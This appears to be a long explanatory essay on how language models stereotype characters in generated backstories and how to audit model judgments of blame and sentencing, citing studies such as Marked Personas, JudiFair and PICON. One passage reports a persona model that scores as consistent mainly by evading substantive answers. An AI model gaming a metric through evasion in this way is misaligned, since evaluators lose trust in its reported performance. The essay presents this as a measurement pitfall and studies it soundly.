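Wu asked for defendants who fit a stereotype when building JuryBench, but a model may add a stereotype without being asked when a prompt contains a demographic label. Suppose a developer requests a backstory for a Black mother, and the model describes a woman of unshakeable strength who has carried her family through every hardship. When she tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me," readers may be less likely to think she is lonely, because they have just read that she copes with everything.

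Such a backstory can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check. First, it may contain a stereotype, which a careful reader can spot in a single text. Second, characters from the same group may be too alike, which shows up only across many characters. A single non-binary character who is tired of people ignoring their pronouns is believable, so the problem becomes visible only when a hundred of them talk about little else. Third, the backstory may present an outsider's view of the group as the group's own. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) quotes GPT-4 playing a person with impaired vision, who says of immigration that they cannot "fully see the images of crowds at the border". Researchers can find out whether people with impaired vision talk like that only by asking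 some of them.

### Words that set a group apart

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) presents a method for finding stereotypes without a predefined list. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The method relies on *markedness*, the habit of naming a person's group only when it differs from an assumed default. American writers often mention that someone is Black but rarely that someone is white, so the researchers treated "white" and "man" as defaults and looked for words that distinguished descriptions of other groups from descriptions of these.

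Suppose "resilience" makes up 30 of every 10,000 words about Black women and 3 of every 10,000 about white people. The odds of the word are about ten times as high for Black women, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. Without a correction for how common the word is overall, the standard error of this logarithm is √(1/30 + 1/3), or about 0.61. Dividing 2.3 by 0.61 gives a z-score of 3.8, well above the threshold of 1.96. To count as distinctive of Black women, the word must also pass the same test against descriptions of men.

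The distinctive words for white people were mostly plain descriptions, such as "blue", "blond" and "freckles". The words for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and the words for Middle Eastern people included "headscarf" and "religious". The statistic only finds differences, so a researcher still has to decide which ones are stereotypes. For example, "braids" is also on the list for Black women, but describing someone's hairstyle claims much less about them than describing their temperament.

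A ready-made list of stereotypes did worse. GPT-3.5 used more words from a list of Black stereotypes when describing white people than when describing Black people, because the list included "tall" and "athletic", which the model often used for white people. The list also had no words for praising strength, which the model often did when describing Black women.

### When praise narrows a character

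None of the distinctive words was negative. The descriptions had an average sentiment of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −1 to +1. But "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. They also argue that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal.

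A resilient sufferer is also a flat character, because readers can predict her response to almost anything. If patience is all they know of her, they may see her anger as a lapse, even if they would find the same anger ordinary in someone else. The virtuous victim effect may lead them to admire her too readily. *Marked Personas* measured wording, not readers' reactions, so these effects on blame are untested.

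Reversing the stereotype does not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Calling people independent only when they are women implies that independence is unusual in women. In fiction too, stories about women of colour featured determination, dreams and hard work, while the only words that distinguished stories about the default groups, apart from explicit labels, were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

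### Measuring caricature

A group identity can also dominate a character so much that they barely respond to the situation. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) calls this caricature, which requires both *individuation* and *exaggeration*. The character's answers show individuation if a classifier can tell them from those of an unspecified "person". This alone is not a fault, since groups do differ in their views. The answers show exaggeration if they resemble what the model writes for that group when given no topic.

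To measure exaggeration, the researchers use distinctive words to build a scale from the topic to the group. They then calculate

exaggeration = (character on topic − unspecified person on topic) / (character with no topic − unspecified person on topic),

where each term is a position on that scale. If the unspecified person scores 0.1, the character with no topic 0.6 and the character on the topic 0.3, exaggeration is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that the topic has made almost no difference to what the character says.

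In simulated forum posts, GPT-4 exaggerated non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative characters the most. When the topic was computers and electronics, a character with no specified social group wrote about electronics, while a non-binary character wrote about identity. GPT-4 also exaggerated characters more on general topics, such as health, than on specific ones. Role-play about a detailed quarrel may therefore produce less caricature than a general prompt about family life.

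A low score does not rule out stereotypes. The women GPT-4 simulated had low scores, yet one, given no topic, chose to praise her new vacuum cleaner. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people, later adopted the measure as a benchmark for reproducing earlier results, so a system can do well on it by caricaturing people as much as the original simulations did.

### Insiders, outsiders and models

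Wang and colleagues collected answers from members of the groups themselves, which neither of these measures uses. Their study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they questioned people who held it and outsiders asked to imagine holding it. In the summer of 2023, they put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, telling them to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America.

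The researchers argue that online text seldom records who wrote it. When a passage mentions a group, the writer may well be an outsider, so a model given only the group's name will draw on what outsiders say about it. To test this, they converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then checked whether a model's answer was closer to the nearest insider's or the nearest outsider's. They also used five other measures to compare the wording, meaning and ratings of the answers.

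For the question of what life is like in American society, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. To explain the result for white people, Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans rarely comment on their own race, so most text about whiteness comes from others.

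Political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to outsiders' answers than to insiders' in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for white people. This pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword something positively. All six measures are calculated from the same answers, so 16 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 16 independent results. Insiders and outsiders also often gave similar answers, so there was less difference for a model to get wrong.

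Questions about a group's own experience are the closest to a backstory. In answers to these questions, the outsider's view was most evident for white, non-binary and visually impaired people. Wang and colleagues consider this harmful even when the content is flattering, because outsiders have a long history of speaking for disabled people. For instance, relatives of autistic people may press for medical treatment when autistic people want accommodation and less stigma.

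### Why a hundred answers sound alike

The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five ratings. This figure is a little uncertain because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', but measures of wording and meaning also showed less variation in the models' answers. When describing being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned other people ignoring their pronouns, whereas one human participant described using both "he" and "they".

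Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to cross-entropy, the loss function that models minimise when they learn to predict text, which they say rewards the likelier answer. That explanation is doubtful. Suppose 70% of a group would answer yes to a question and 30% no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61,

while one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.39. The function therefore rewards a model for matching the spread of answers, and sampling from a perfect predictor would reproduce the minority.

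Later training as an assistant is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suspect it in the GPT models. One of the open models had been trained on data without moralising answers, and its answers were still flatter than people's. But none of the four was a base model, so the study can't separate the two explanations. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a much larger study, with data from about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. That study found that assistant training made models worse at predicting what people do, and that the effect grew with each generation of models.

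What developers can do about flattening depends on its cause. Wang and colleagues expect it to persist in newer models as long as the loss function stays the same. If assistant training causes the flattening, developers can avoid some of it by generating backstories with a base model, as Kang and colleagues did.

### Names, randomness and a cat called George

Wang and colleagues tested three remedies. The first replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, since online text is more often linked to an author's name than to a stated race. This generally moved answers for Black men and women closer to those of insiders, though not all the way. Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names helped less for white people, and they can't help with an identity they don't signal, such as impaired vision.

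The second remedy was to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual phrases as people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. Its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

The third dropped demographic labels. For tasks that need only a wide range of ideas, such as anticipating the harms of an app for renting personalities, personas built from everyday details ("i have a cat named george") produced the widest range in three of the four models. Star signs did as well as race or gender in some cases. Part of the gain was superficial, because the models often repeated the persona's details in their answers.

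Asked to comment on a friend's move to another planet, GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a white man, though the question wasn't about race or gender. Treating an identity as if it determined how a person talks is called essentialising, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists it among the main errors in using models to replace people.

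### A persona who is always happy

A character can be factually accurate and still be a stereotype, as Wu, Wang and colleagues show in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (December 2025). They studied Persona-L, a tool that lets designers create and chat with a character who has Down syndrome. The user picks the character's age, occupation and abilities, and the model bases its answers on published accounts of real lives. The researchers added a detector that highlights stereotyped sentences and gives the reason for each.

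Ten people assessed the tool, including parents, siblings, teachers and therapists. Each created three personas, talked at length with one, and marked any stereotypes before seeing what the detector had flagged. They found much of the content accurate, such as a love of Taylor Swift and the use of checklists and visual schedules. But one parent called the result "one note", and a step-sister complained that "everything has an exclamation point". The personas never seemed frustrated, bored or sad.

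The form made some faults worse. Persona-L did not allow ages above 40 because its source material covered people aged 10 to 40. Some raters took this limit as a claim that people with Down syndrome die young. Raters also found the answers too long and polished.

Some raters also generalised in their objections. One thought that only a "very high functioning" person could work in customer service, and another that people with Down syndrome are never strong at teamwork. Other raters stressed that some people with Down syndrome speak in single words while others are fluent. None of the raters had Down syndrome, so the study replaced a model's outside view with that of relatives and professionals. They know individuals well, but they are still speaking for other people, which Wang and colleagues warn about.

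The stereotype detector was little help. It scored 99% on Down syndrome stereotypes in testing, but the test included only 34 of them, and GPT-4 had written most of the examples in that category. In use, it flagged neutral sentences. Because it scores one sentence at a time, it also can't detect when every sentence in an answer is cheerful. Basing answers on real accounts lowered the average stereotype score from 34.92 for GPT-4o to 33.64 for Persona-L. Across 864 pairs of answers, this difference is statistically significant but very small (Cohen's d below 0.1).

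Making a character constantly cheerful affects whether readers blame him, as well as how realistic he seems. One mother said that when her adult son ordered a whiskey, the server turned to her. If a character like him snapped at the server, readers who knew him only as sunny and childlike might excuse him as they would a child, and so miss that he had a good reason to be angry. On Strawson's account, exempting a capable adult from blame means not taking him seriously as someone who can answer for what he does.

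### Crediting the person or the circumstances

Stereotypes can also enter when a model explains why something happened. In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), Raj, Banerjee and colleagues gave three open models about 140,000 prompts in which a person of a given gender, race, religion or nationality succeeds or fails, for example by winning a maths competition. The model chose between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The researchers then calculated

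d = (p effort + p ability) − (p difficulty + p luck),

where each p is the probability the model gave to that explanation. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 give a d of 0.4, so the model mainly credits the person. (This d is unrelated to Cohen's.)

Raj and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that models favour dominant groups. The models credited or blamed Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women personally more often than men from the same groups. They mostly attributed the outcomes of both white and Black men to circumstances. They often held Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people personally responsible for failure, which doesn't fit a simple split between dominant and marginalised groups.

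Adding a second person for comparison had a clearer effect. When two people failed at the same task, all three models blamed each of them more personally than when that person failed alone. When two people succeeded, Qwen gave them less personal credit, especially if they were East Asian, while the other two models gave them more.

In the test with one person, Raj and colleagues checked whether each group's d differed from zero, which doesn't establish that two groups differ from each other. The measure d also combines effort with ability, although the difference between them matters most for blame. Suppose a model gives a failing student a 60% chance of low effort and a 10% chance of low ability, and reverses those figures for another student. Both have a d of 0.4, but according to Weiner's theory, people are more likely to feel anger toward the first student and pity toward the second.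 Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate causes a person can control from causes the person can't, so their results can't show which groups the models blame and which they treat as incapable.

### Different biographies, similar conduct

Characters with varied biographies can still behave alike. In *PERSONAWEAVER*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) used GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.5 to generate characters for ten realistic and fantastical settings. Existing methods gave the characters different jobs, homes and hobbies. But when the researchers asked them about ten moral norms and gave them ten everyday questions, nearly all endorsed the norms and answered helpfully. Telling the model to vary the characters' values changed their descriptions more than their morals, which still centred on compassion, loyalty and duty.

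PERSONAWEAVER instead chooses a character's behavior separately from their biography. It picks one of eight moral positions, much like those in *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, and one of eight ways of reacting to questions, such as hesitating, teasing or refusing, then combines them with a randomly assembled biography. A character's occupation or family background therefore doesn't affect which morals they get, which should weaken stereotyped pairings.

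The characters disagreed more about the norms and sometimes dodged or refused questions. Much of this variety comes from the instructions, since a character told to refuse will often refuse. The researchers did not compare the characters with people or measure stereotypes by social group. Sixty-four combinations of morals and manner improve on one helpful personality, but two characters who share a combination may still be very similar.

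A stereotype can make a character behave consistently, so consistency alone does not show that the character is well drawn. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models personas defined by occupation, mood, personality or politics, then examined traits the personas did not specify. In the model they analyse most closely, the economist was introverted and characters with every other occupation were extroverted. Sad characters were less conscientious than happy ones.

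Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 when a persona always shows the same trait and 1 when its answers divide evenly. If nine of ten answers are introverted, entropy is 0.47. When Llama 3.3 70B played people with various jobs, it was less consistent about the assigned occupation (0.23) than about personality (0.16) and happiness (0.05), which no one had assigned. Some of this consistency comes from stereotypes and some from the models' default of being happy and agreeable. The researchers point out that consistent answers are not necessarily ethical.

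### Does a richer backstory help?

Some evidence suggests that detail helps keep characters from being reduced to their social group. Long interviews brought Kang and colleagues' personas closer to real partisans than lists of traits did. Specific topics reduced caricature in *CoMPosT*, and everyday details widened the range of answers more than demographic labels did. A reader who knows that a mother left her choir after a quarrel over seating, and hates asking neighbours for a lift, has less need to rely on the stereotype of the strong Black woman.

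But when a model invents the detail, it may only elaborate on the character's group label. A longer self-description gave GPT-4 more room to write about ancestral strength, and real accounts did little to make Persona-L less cheerful. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile. On average, 41.6% of the models' claims went beyond what the facts supported. The share ranged from 27% for concrete tasks such as choosing a birthday gift to 59% for imaginative ones such as describing the person's apartment.

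The judge, another model, labelled only 10.5% of the claims as stereotypes and 31.1% as plain invention. This suggests that most added detail is not stereotyped, which counts in favour of richer backstories. However, judging claims one at a time may miss a pattern across characters. A taste for indie rock looks like harmless invention in one software engineer, but not if the model gives it to most of them. Invention is acceptable in fiction but is a fault when the character stands in for a real person.

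Unsupported claims made up 44.8% of claims about people who fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 37.0% of claims about people who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The gap appeared in all 12 models. A developer who wants a character to be an individual should therefore supply some details, including at least one that is unexpected for the character's social group, before asking a model to write the rest.

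## How to test whether characters are judged consistently

A model's verdict on a well-drawn character may still change with an irrelevant detail, such as her hometown. A developer can test for this with a scene like the opening example of the mother who wants her daughter at home more, though much of the work comes before any model judges the scene.

### Preparing the versions

The dialogue has to stay the same in every version, including the punctuation and speaker labels. It is best to finish the scene first and then write backstories that fit it, as Shen and colleagues did. If a backstory makes a line sound odd, the tester should rewrite the backstory, not the line.

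Next, the testers should list the facts that the backstories will contain and predict how each one should affect blame and, separately, sympathy. They should write these predictions down before seeing any results, because it is easy to think of a reason why a detail mattered once a model has reacted to it. The mother's job at a pharmacy should change neither blame nor sympathy. Her husband's death should raise sympathy for her, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it should lower blame. Having secretly read her daughter's messages should raise blame. If the testers can't agree on how a fact should affect the judgment, they should mark it as disputed and report any shift it causes without counting the shift as an error.

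The tester then writes four short histories and adds a version with none:

| Version | Backstory |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Neutral | Her flat overlooks a small park in Leeds. Last year she started working at a pharmacy. |
| Favourable | Her husband died of a stroke in March. Last year she started working at a pharmacy. |
| Unfavourable | Her flat overlooks a small park in Leeds. Last year she secretly read her daughter's messages. |
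| Mixed | Her husband died of a stroke in March. Last year she secretly read her daughter's messages. |

Every sentence has eight words, so length can't explain a difference in judgment between the histories. The version without a history is a baseline, which Shen and colleagues' human study lacked. The neutral version shows whether just knowing more about someone changes the judgment. To test whether an irrelevant detail changes it, the tester can compare the neutral version with a copy that changes the pharmacy to a bakery.

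The mixed version includes both the favourable fact and the unfavourable one, so it shows whether one changes the weight of the other. Suppose a judge's average blame is 4 out of 10 for the neutral version, 3 for the favourable one and 7 for the unfavourable one. If grief lowers blame by the same amount when the mother has also read her daughter's messages, the mixed version should score 6. A score of 7 would mean that grief no longer lowers blame once she has done something wrong. The tester should also swap the order of the two facts, in case the judge gives more weight to whichever comes last.

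People then need to check that nothing else changed. For the edited Reddit posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers answer five yes-or-no questions about each of 100 edits. All 100 kept the central conflict, and 94 passed every check. The other six had minor problems, such as a change of tone, an awkwardly placed sentence or a detail that did not fit. Minor flaws can still matter when the effect is small. At the same 6% rate, 200 pairs would include about 12 flawed ones, which could look like bias if they all pushed the verdict the same way. It is worth having someone who doesn't know the verdicts check every pair in which the verdict flipped, along with a sample of the others.

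### Running the judges

Each version should go to the judge several times, each time in a new conversation, because identical prompts can produce different answers even at temperature 0, the least random setting.

All versions should have the same number of runs. Suppose a model blames the narrator of a borderline story in 30% of runs. The chance that a majority of three runs blames the narrator is only

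3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 21.6%.

If a tester compares the majority of three runs on the original with a single run on an edited copy, the edit will seem to raise blame by 8 points even if it has no effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared their versions this way. Their trivial edits flipped verdicts in both directions about equally often, so the distortion was probably small there, but comparing equal numbers of runs avoids it.

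Several models should act as judges, and the model that wrote the backstories should not be one of them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left Gemini, which wrote their edits, off the panel because models may favour text they generated. The test should cover every judge persona users can choose. It should also use at least two question formats, including the one users will see, because the format alone can change many verdicts.

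The tester should ask separate questions about blame and sympathy for both the mother and the daughter, because a backstory can make one character look worse while giving the other an excuse. Asking each question in its own conversation keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. The sympathy question should cover only concern for the character, since a reader can feel sorry for a widow without identifying with her.

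Evidence from a related task, which did not involve blame, suggests that separate scores can improve a model's judgments. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise whether a reply suits a given personality. Models that gave one overall score tended to overrate replies that were fluent but out of character. The researchers instead scored the reply's purpose, its attitude toward the other person and its style, then averaged the three. On their hardest test, this raised the share of cases in which Qwen2.5 ranked the right match above every wrong one from 36.5% to 68.2%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, reached 44.6% with a single score. Part of the gain probably comes from fewer ties, since Qwen2.5's score on a more lenient measure rose only from 71.7% to 80.9%.

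### Counting the flips

In an invented example, a tester changes one irrelevant detail in 200 matched pairs, each from a different scene. The model's verdict flips towards blame in 24 pairs and away from blame in 6. The flip rate is 30 / 200 = 15%, and the net shift is (24 − 6) / 200 = 9%.

*McNemar's test* checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 170 pairs in which the verdict stayed the same. If the detail had no directional effect, each of the 30 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the tester would expect about 15 in each direction. The statistic is

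(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 18² / 30 = 10.8.

If there were no directional effect, a value this large would occur about once in a thousand tests, so p is about 0.001. The formula is an approximation, and with so few flips an exact coin-toss calculation is better. It gives a p-value of 0.0014, which leads to the same conclusion. The size of the net shift is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 14%.

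If 15 verdicts had flipped each way, the flip rate would still be 15%, but the net shift and McNemar's statistic would both be 0. The model might be erratic, but there would be no sign of an overall bias towards or away from blame.

Some studies define the net shift differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva divide the difference by the number of directional flips instead of the number of pairs, which gives 18 / 30 = 0.6 in this example. Their version measures how one-sided the flips are, so a bias that affects only 3 verdicts in 10,000 can still get the maximum score. Dividing by all pairs shows how many users would notice the bias.

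### A large audit of sentencing

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) carried out a much larger audit in *LLMs on Trial*. Their benchmark, JudiFair, starts with 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments and varies 65 factors with 161 possible values in total, which gives 177,100 case versions (1,100 × 161). They told sixteen models to act as a judge and return a sentence in months.

Twenty-five of the factors concern the crime, the defendant or the victim. The other 40 concern the procedure, including the court, the lawyers, the judge and whether the trial was broadcast online. Each factor appears as one sentence, such as "Defendant is female", while the rest of the case stays the same.

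Hu and colleagues excluded cases in which the law makes the tested factor relevant. Occupation can matter in a bribery case, for example, because some offences apply only to officials, so they left such crimes out of the occupation test. They also excluded defendants under 18 or over 75 from the age test because Chinese law treats them differently. The total of 177,100 includes every combination of document and value, so fewer comparisons must have remained after these exclusions.

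A few of the remaining factors are harder to classify. Serious cases tend to go to higher courts, so the court's level is a clue to the sentence a real judge gave, but it should not make the sentence harsher when the prompt already gives the facts of the crime. The court's level and whether the defendant faced restrictions before trial were among the factors with the most widespread effects.

#### The three measures

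*Inconsistency* is the share of documents in which the sentence changes when one factor changes. Factors with more usable documents count for more. If gender changes the sentence in 150 of 1,000 documents and occupation changes it in 50 of 500, inconsistency is 200 / 1,500, or 13.3%.

*Bias* is a shift in a consistent direction. Hu and colleagues estimated it with a regression that compares each document with its own altered copies:

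ln(sentence + 1) = effect of the factor + effect of the document + error.

GLM 4 gave prison sentences about 7% longer when the prompt said the judge had no savings instead of a million yuan. This is an effect of 0.07, because the outcome is the logarithm of sentence length. On a five-year sentence, it adds about four months. The prompt also told GLM 4 that it *was* the judge, so the detail about savings may have worked partly as a persona.

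*Unequal inaccuracy*, which Hu and colleagues call imbalanced inaccuracy, means the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both a man and a woman, and a model gives him 100 and her 200. The model is biased but equally inaccurate for both, since each sentence is off by 50 months. If it gives him 150 and her 200, it is both biased and unequally inaccurate.

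#### What the audit found

In the main runs, at temperature 0, changing one factor changed the sentence in an average of about 21% of documents across the 15 models in the results table. The rate ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B.

Hu and colleagues tested 96 differences between values for bias in each model. At their threshold of p < 0.1, chance would produce about ten significant results. The summary table lists 26 for GLM 4 Flash, 39 for Phi 4, and 12 for LFM 40B, the only model without a significant overall bias. The exact counts are uncertain because the detailed list for GLM 4 Flash contains more effects than the summary table. The overall test also overstates significance because it treats the 96 results as independent, even though they come from overlapping documents. Even with these problems, Phi 4's count is hard to attribute to chance.

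Hu and colleagues report unequal inaccuracy in 14 of the 15 models, though the result for LFM 40B was borderline. All the models predicted sentence lengths poorly, with an average error of about 65 months. The models date from 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized, so JudiFair is now more useful as a method than as a guide to current models.

Models with more inconsistency tended to have fewer significant biases, and LFM 40B had the most inconsistency and the fewest significant biases. Randomness can hide a bias. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, Phi 4's inconsistency rose from 17% to 77% and its number of significant biases fell from 39 to 12, but this doesn't mean Phi 4 became fairer. The main inconsistency figures also lack a baseline for random variation, so we can't tell how much of LFM 40B's 58.8% would have appeared if the tester had changed nothing.

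More accurate models tended to have more biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn the biases of real courts as they learn to predict the sentences those courts give. Randomness may partly explain the pattern, because it makes a model less accurate and its biases harder to detect.

### When the verdict ought to change

A relevant fact, such as the mother secretly reading her daughter's messages, should change the verdict. The best available guide to how much it should change is usually the shift in people's judgments, which is the baseline for excess shift.

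That standard is imperfect, because people have biases too. *Equality before the Law* (2021) measured the consistency of real Chinese judgments and found that sentencing varied between regions much more than between men and women. A model that predicted those judgments perfectly would reproduce the regional differences. JudiFair's measure of unequal inaccuracy has the same weakness because it uses real sentences as the correct answers. It also compares every altered copy of a case with the original sentence, so if the real defendant was a man, it compares the female version with the sentence that a man received.

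Some checks, such as whether the judgments are in the right order, don't need a human standard. For example, four documented invasions of the daughter's privacy should not lead to less blame than one.

The tester can also check whether a relevant fact counts equally for different people. Suppose reading the messages raises a mother's blame from 4 to 6 and a father's from 4 to 8. The tester can ask why the increase is twice as large for the father without knowing what the ideal increase would be.

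When human ratings are necessary, it helps to recruit people who are likely to disagree, such as parents and adults who grew up with controlling parents. The tester should report the range of their answers as well as the average. If a model's shift falls within that range, it is not clearly an error, even if it differs from the average.

### Staying in character is a different test

Several "consistency" benchmarks test whether a model keeps to its assigned persona. A judge with a prejudiced persona could get a perfect score by being equally prejudiced in every conversation. These tests are still useful before an audit, because if a judge's persona drifts between runs, its verdicts may change for reasons unrelated to the backstory of the character being judged.

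*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) uses a method borrowed from interrogation. In a 50-turn interview, a language model generates questions about a persona's life, basing each new question on earlier answers. The evaluation checks for contradictions, compares claims with facts on the web, and repeats the opening questions at the end. One persona's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944. Kim and colleagues gave 63 people the same interview, and none of the eight groups of personas matched the people's overall score.

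The results also show that evasion can look like consistency. A group called Consistent LLM avoided contradictions in 96% of turns, slightly more often than people (94%), but gave a substantive answer in only 20%. *PICON* combines the two figures so that a low score on either lowers the total, and this group scored 0.31 for internal consistency, compared with 0.90 for people. Audits of blame can have the same problem, because a model that always says both people had their reasons will have a flip rate of zero. Testers should therefore report how often each judge refuses to take a position.

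Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced Consistent LLM in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to stop simulated patients from seeming cured of depression after a few turns of counselling. Another model checked each line against the persona, and training rewarded lines that matched. This improved the match by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for simulated students. The poor *PICON* result doesn't prove that the training caused the evasion, because Consistent LLM used a small Llama model, while five of the other groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

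A persona can also behave differently when the story changes. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three games with the same kinds of choices, in which the player investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a stolen diamond. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how models gathered information as the persona did. Traits stayed more consistent across stories when the description pointed to a specific action, as "prefers learning through conversation" does. Replacing such wording in one persona with more abstract language reduced its consistency across stories by 95%.

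That study did not test moral judgments, but it suggests two precautions. An audit should include several kinds of quarrel, because a judge who seems lenient in family quarrels may not be lenient in workplace ones. A persona instruction such as "ask what happened before assigning fault" may also carry over between scenes better than "be fair-minded".

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer how a character would act from a backstory alone. Each of its 11 invented characters has 1,000 memories. The model gets a selection of these, but no personality profile, and must pick the character's response to a situation from four options. On a sample of 150 questions, people chose correctly 80.8% of the time and the best model 64.0%. Across all 16 models, accuracy was 57.9% for the highly conscientious character but only 28.1% for the one low in conscientiousness,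 barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model may therefore misunderstand a character even after reading her history, especially if she is careless or unreliable.

### How an audit can mislead

The edit may reveal to the model what is being tested. In JudiFair, the statements about the date, time and place of the crime also included an instruction to trust them over anything later in the document. That instruction avoids contradictions but draws attention to the detail. Qwen2.5 72B gave sentences about 2% longer for crimes in summer than in spring, and the emphasis could explain part of that difference. A tester can check by adding an equally prominent statement about something that cannot matter. If the verdict changes just as much, the emphasis is probably responsible.

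Extreme contrasts, like those in Shen and colleagues' histories, also make an effect look larger than it usually is. A contrast may be too extreme if ratings cluster at the ends of the scale or if checkers can immediately tell which version is meant to look bad. Milder versions, such as a mother who read one message by accident, show whether blame rises gradually or jumps at the first hint of wrongdoing.

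A model may match people's ratings more closely when it or a related model wrote the histories. GPT-4 wrote Shen and colleagues' material, and its successor GPT-4o came closest to people's ratings when it read the damning histories. GPT-4o may have been the better judge, or it may have recognised what GPT-4's histories were meant to imply. A test could separate these explanations by having two models each write half of the histories and judge all of them. If each model agrees with people more closely on the half it wrote, authorship is affecting the result.

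Opposite biases can also cancel in an average. Hu and colleagues write that when the defendant's gender mattered, models generally treated women more leniently, but their estimates for individual models are more mixed. GLM 4 gave women sentences about 3% shorter than men's, while GLM 4 Flash gave them sentences about 6% longer and Gemini Flash 1.5 about 11% longer. The average difference across the two GLM models would be little more than 1%. Biases can also cancel within one model if it favours mothers in quarrels about money and fathers in quarrels about school. The main sign of cancellation is a high flip rate with no net shift. If the flip rate is also well above the noise floor, the tester should look at each judge and type of quarrel separately.

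### Repairs

If an irrelevant detail changes the verdict, the simplest fix is to remove it before the model judges the scene. In many quarrels, "parent" can replace "mother", though other details may still suggest the character's gender. This fix doesn't work for relevant facts, because the model needs them to judge the scene.

Mixed backstories are a promising fix for characters who have become all good or all bad. A developer can require every generated backstory to include at least one fact that counts for the character and one that counts against her. Apparently, no one has tested whether this makes models' verdicts fairer. It could also flatten characters in a new way by making them all blandly balanced, and some people do behave badly without a sympathetic reason.

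Another option is to have the model judge the dialogue first, then reveal the character's history and ask what should change in the judgment. The model has to name the fact that changed its verdict, which makes it easier to notice when the verdict depends on a detail such as the character's hometown. Wu had human jurors give verdicts before and after reading the defendant's statement, but only to measure the statement's effect. Nobody appears to have tested whether this method corrects judgments of blame.

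A proper test would need two comparison groups. In one, the model would get the character's history from the start, to show whether giving a first verdict makes it less likely to change its answer. In the other, the model would get the same question twice with no new information, since being asked again may itself prompt a different answer. Researchers should also be careful with the model's stated reasons, because a model can give a sensible explanation for a change that something else caused.

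There is better evidence that unstable cases can be identified in advance. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models gave different verdicts on the same post across runs, the verdict was about twice as likely to change after an edit. An app could submit a quarrel to the model several times and withhold a verdict when the answers differ. This would reduce the number of arbitrary verdicts but would not correct a bias that appears in every run.

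Extra reasoning is a less reliable way to make verdicts consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning models' verdicts matched across three question formats for 37.9% of posts where the models rechecked their conclusions every time, compared with 76.2% where they never did. Rechecking seems to indicate that a case is difficult, without resolving the inconsistency.

Training a model to keep its persona improves the measure it targets, but Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise justified changes. If the controlling mother learns that her daughter has been afraid of her, an apology may count as out of character under the mother's original profile. Developers who use this kind of training should include scenes in which the character has a good reason to change, and reward the model when she does.
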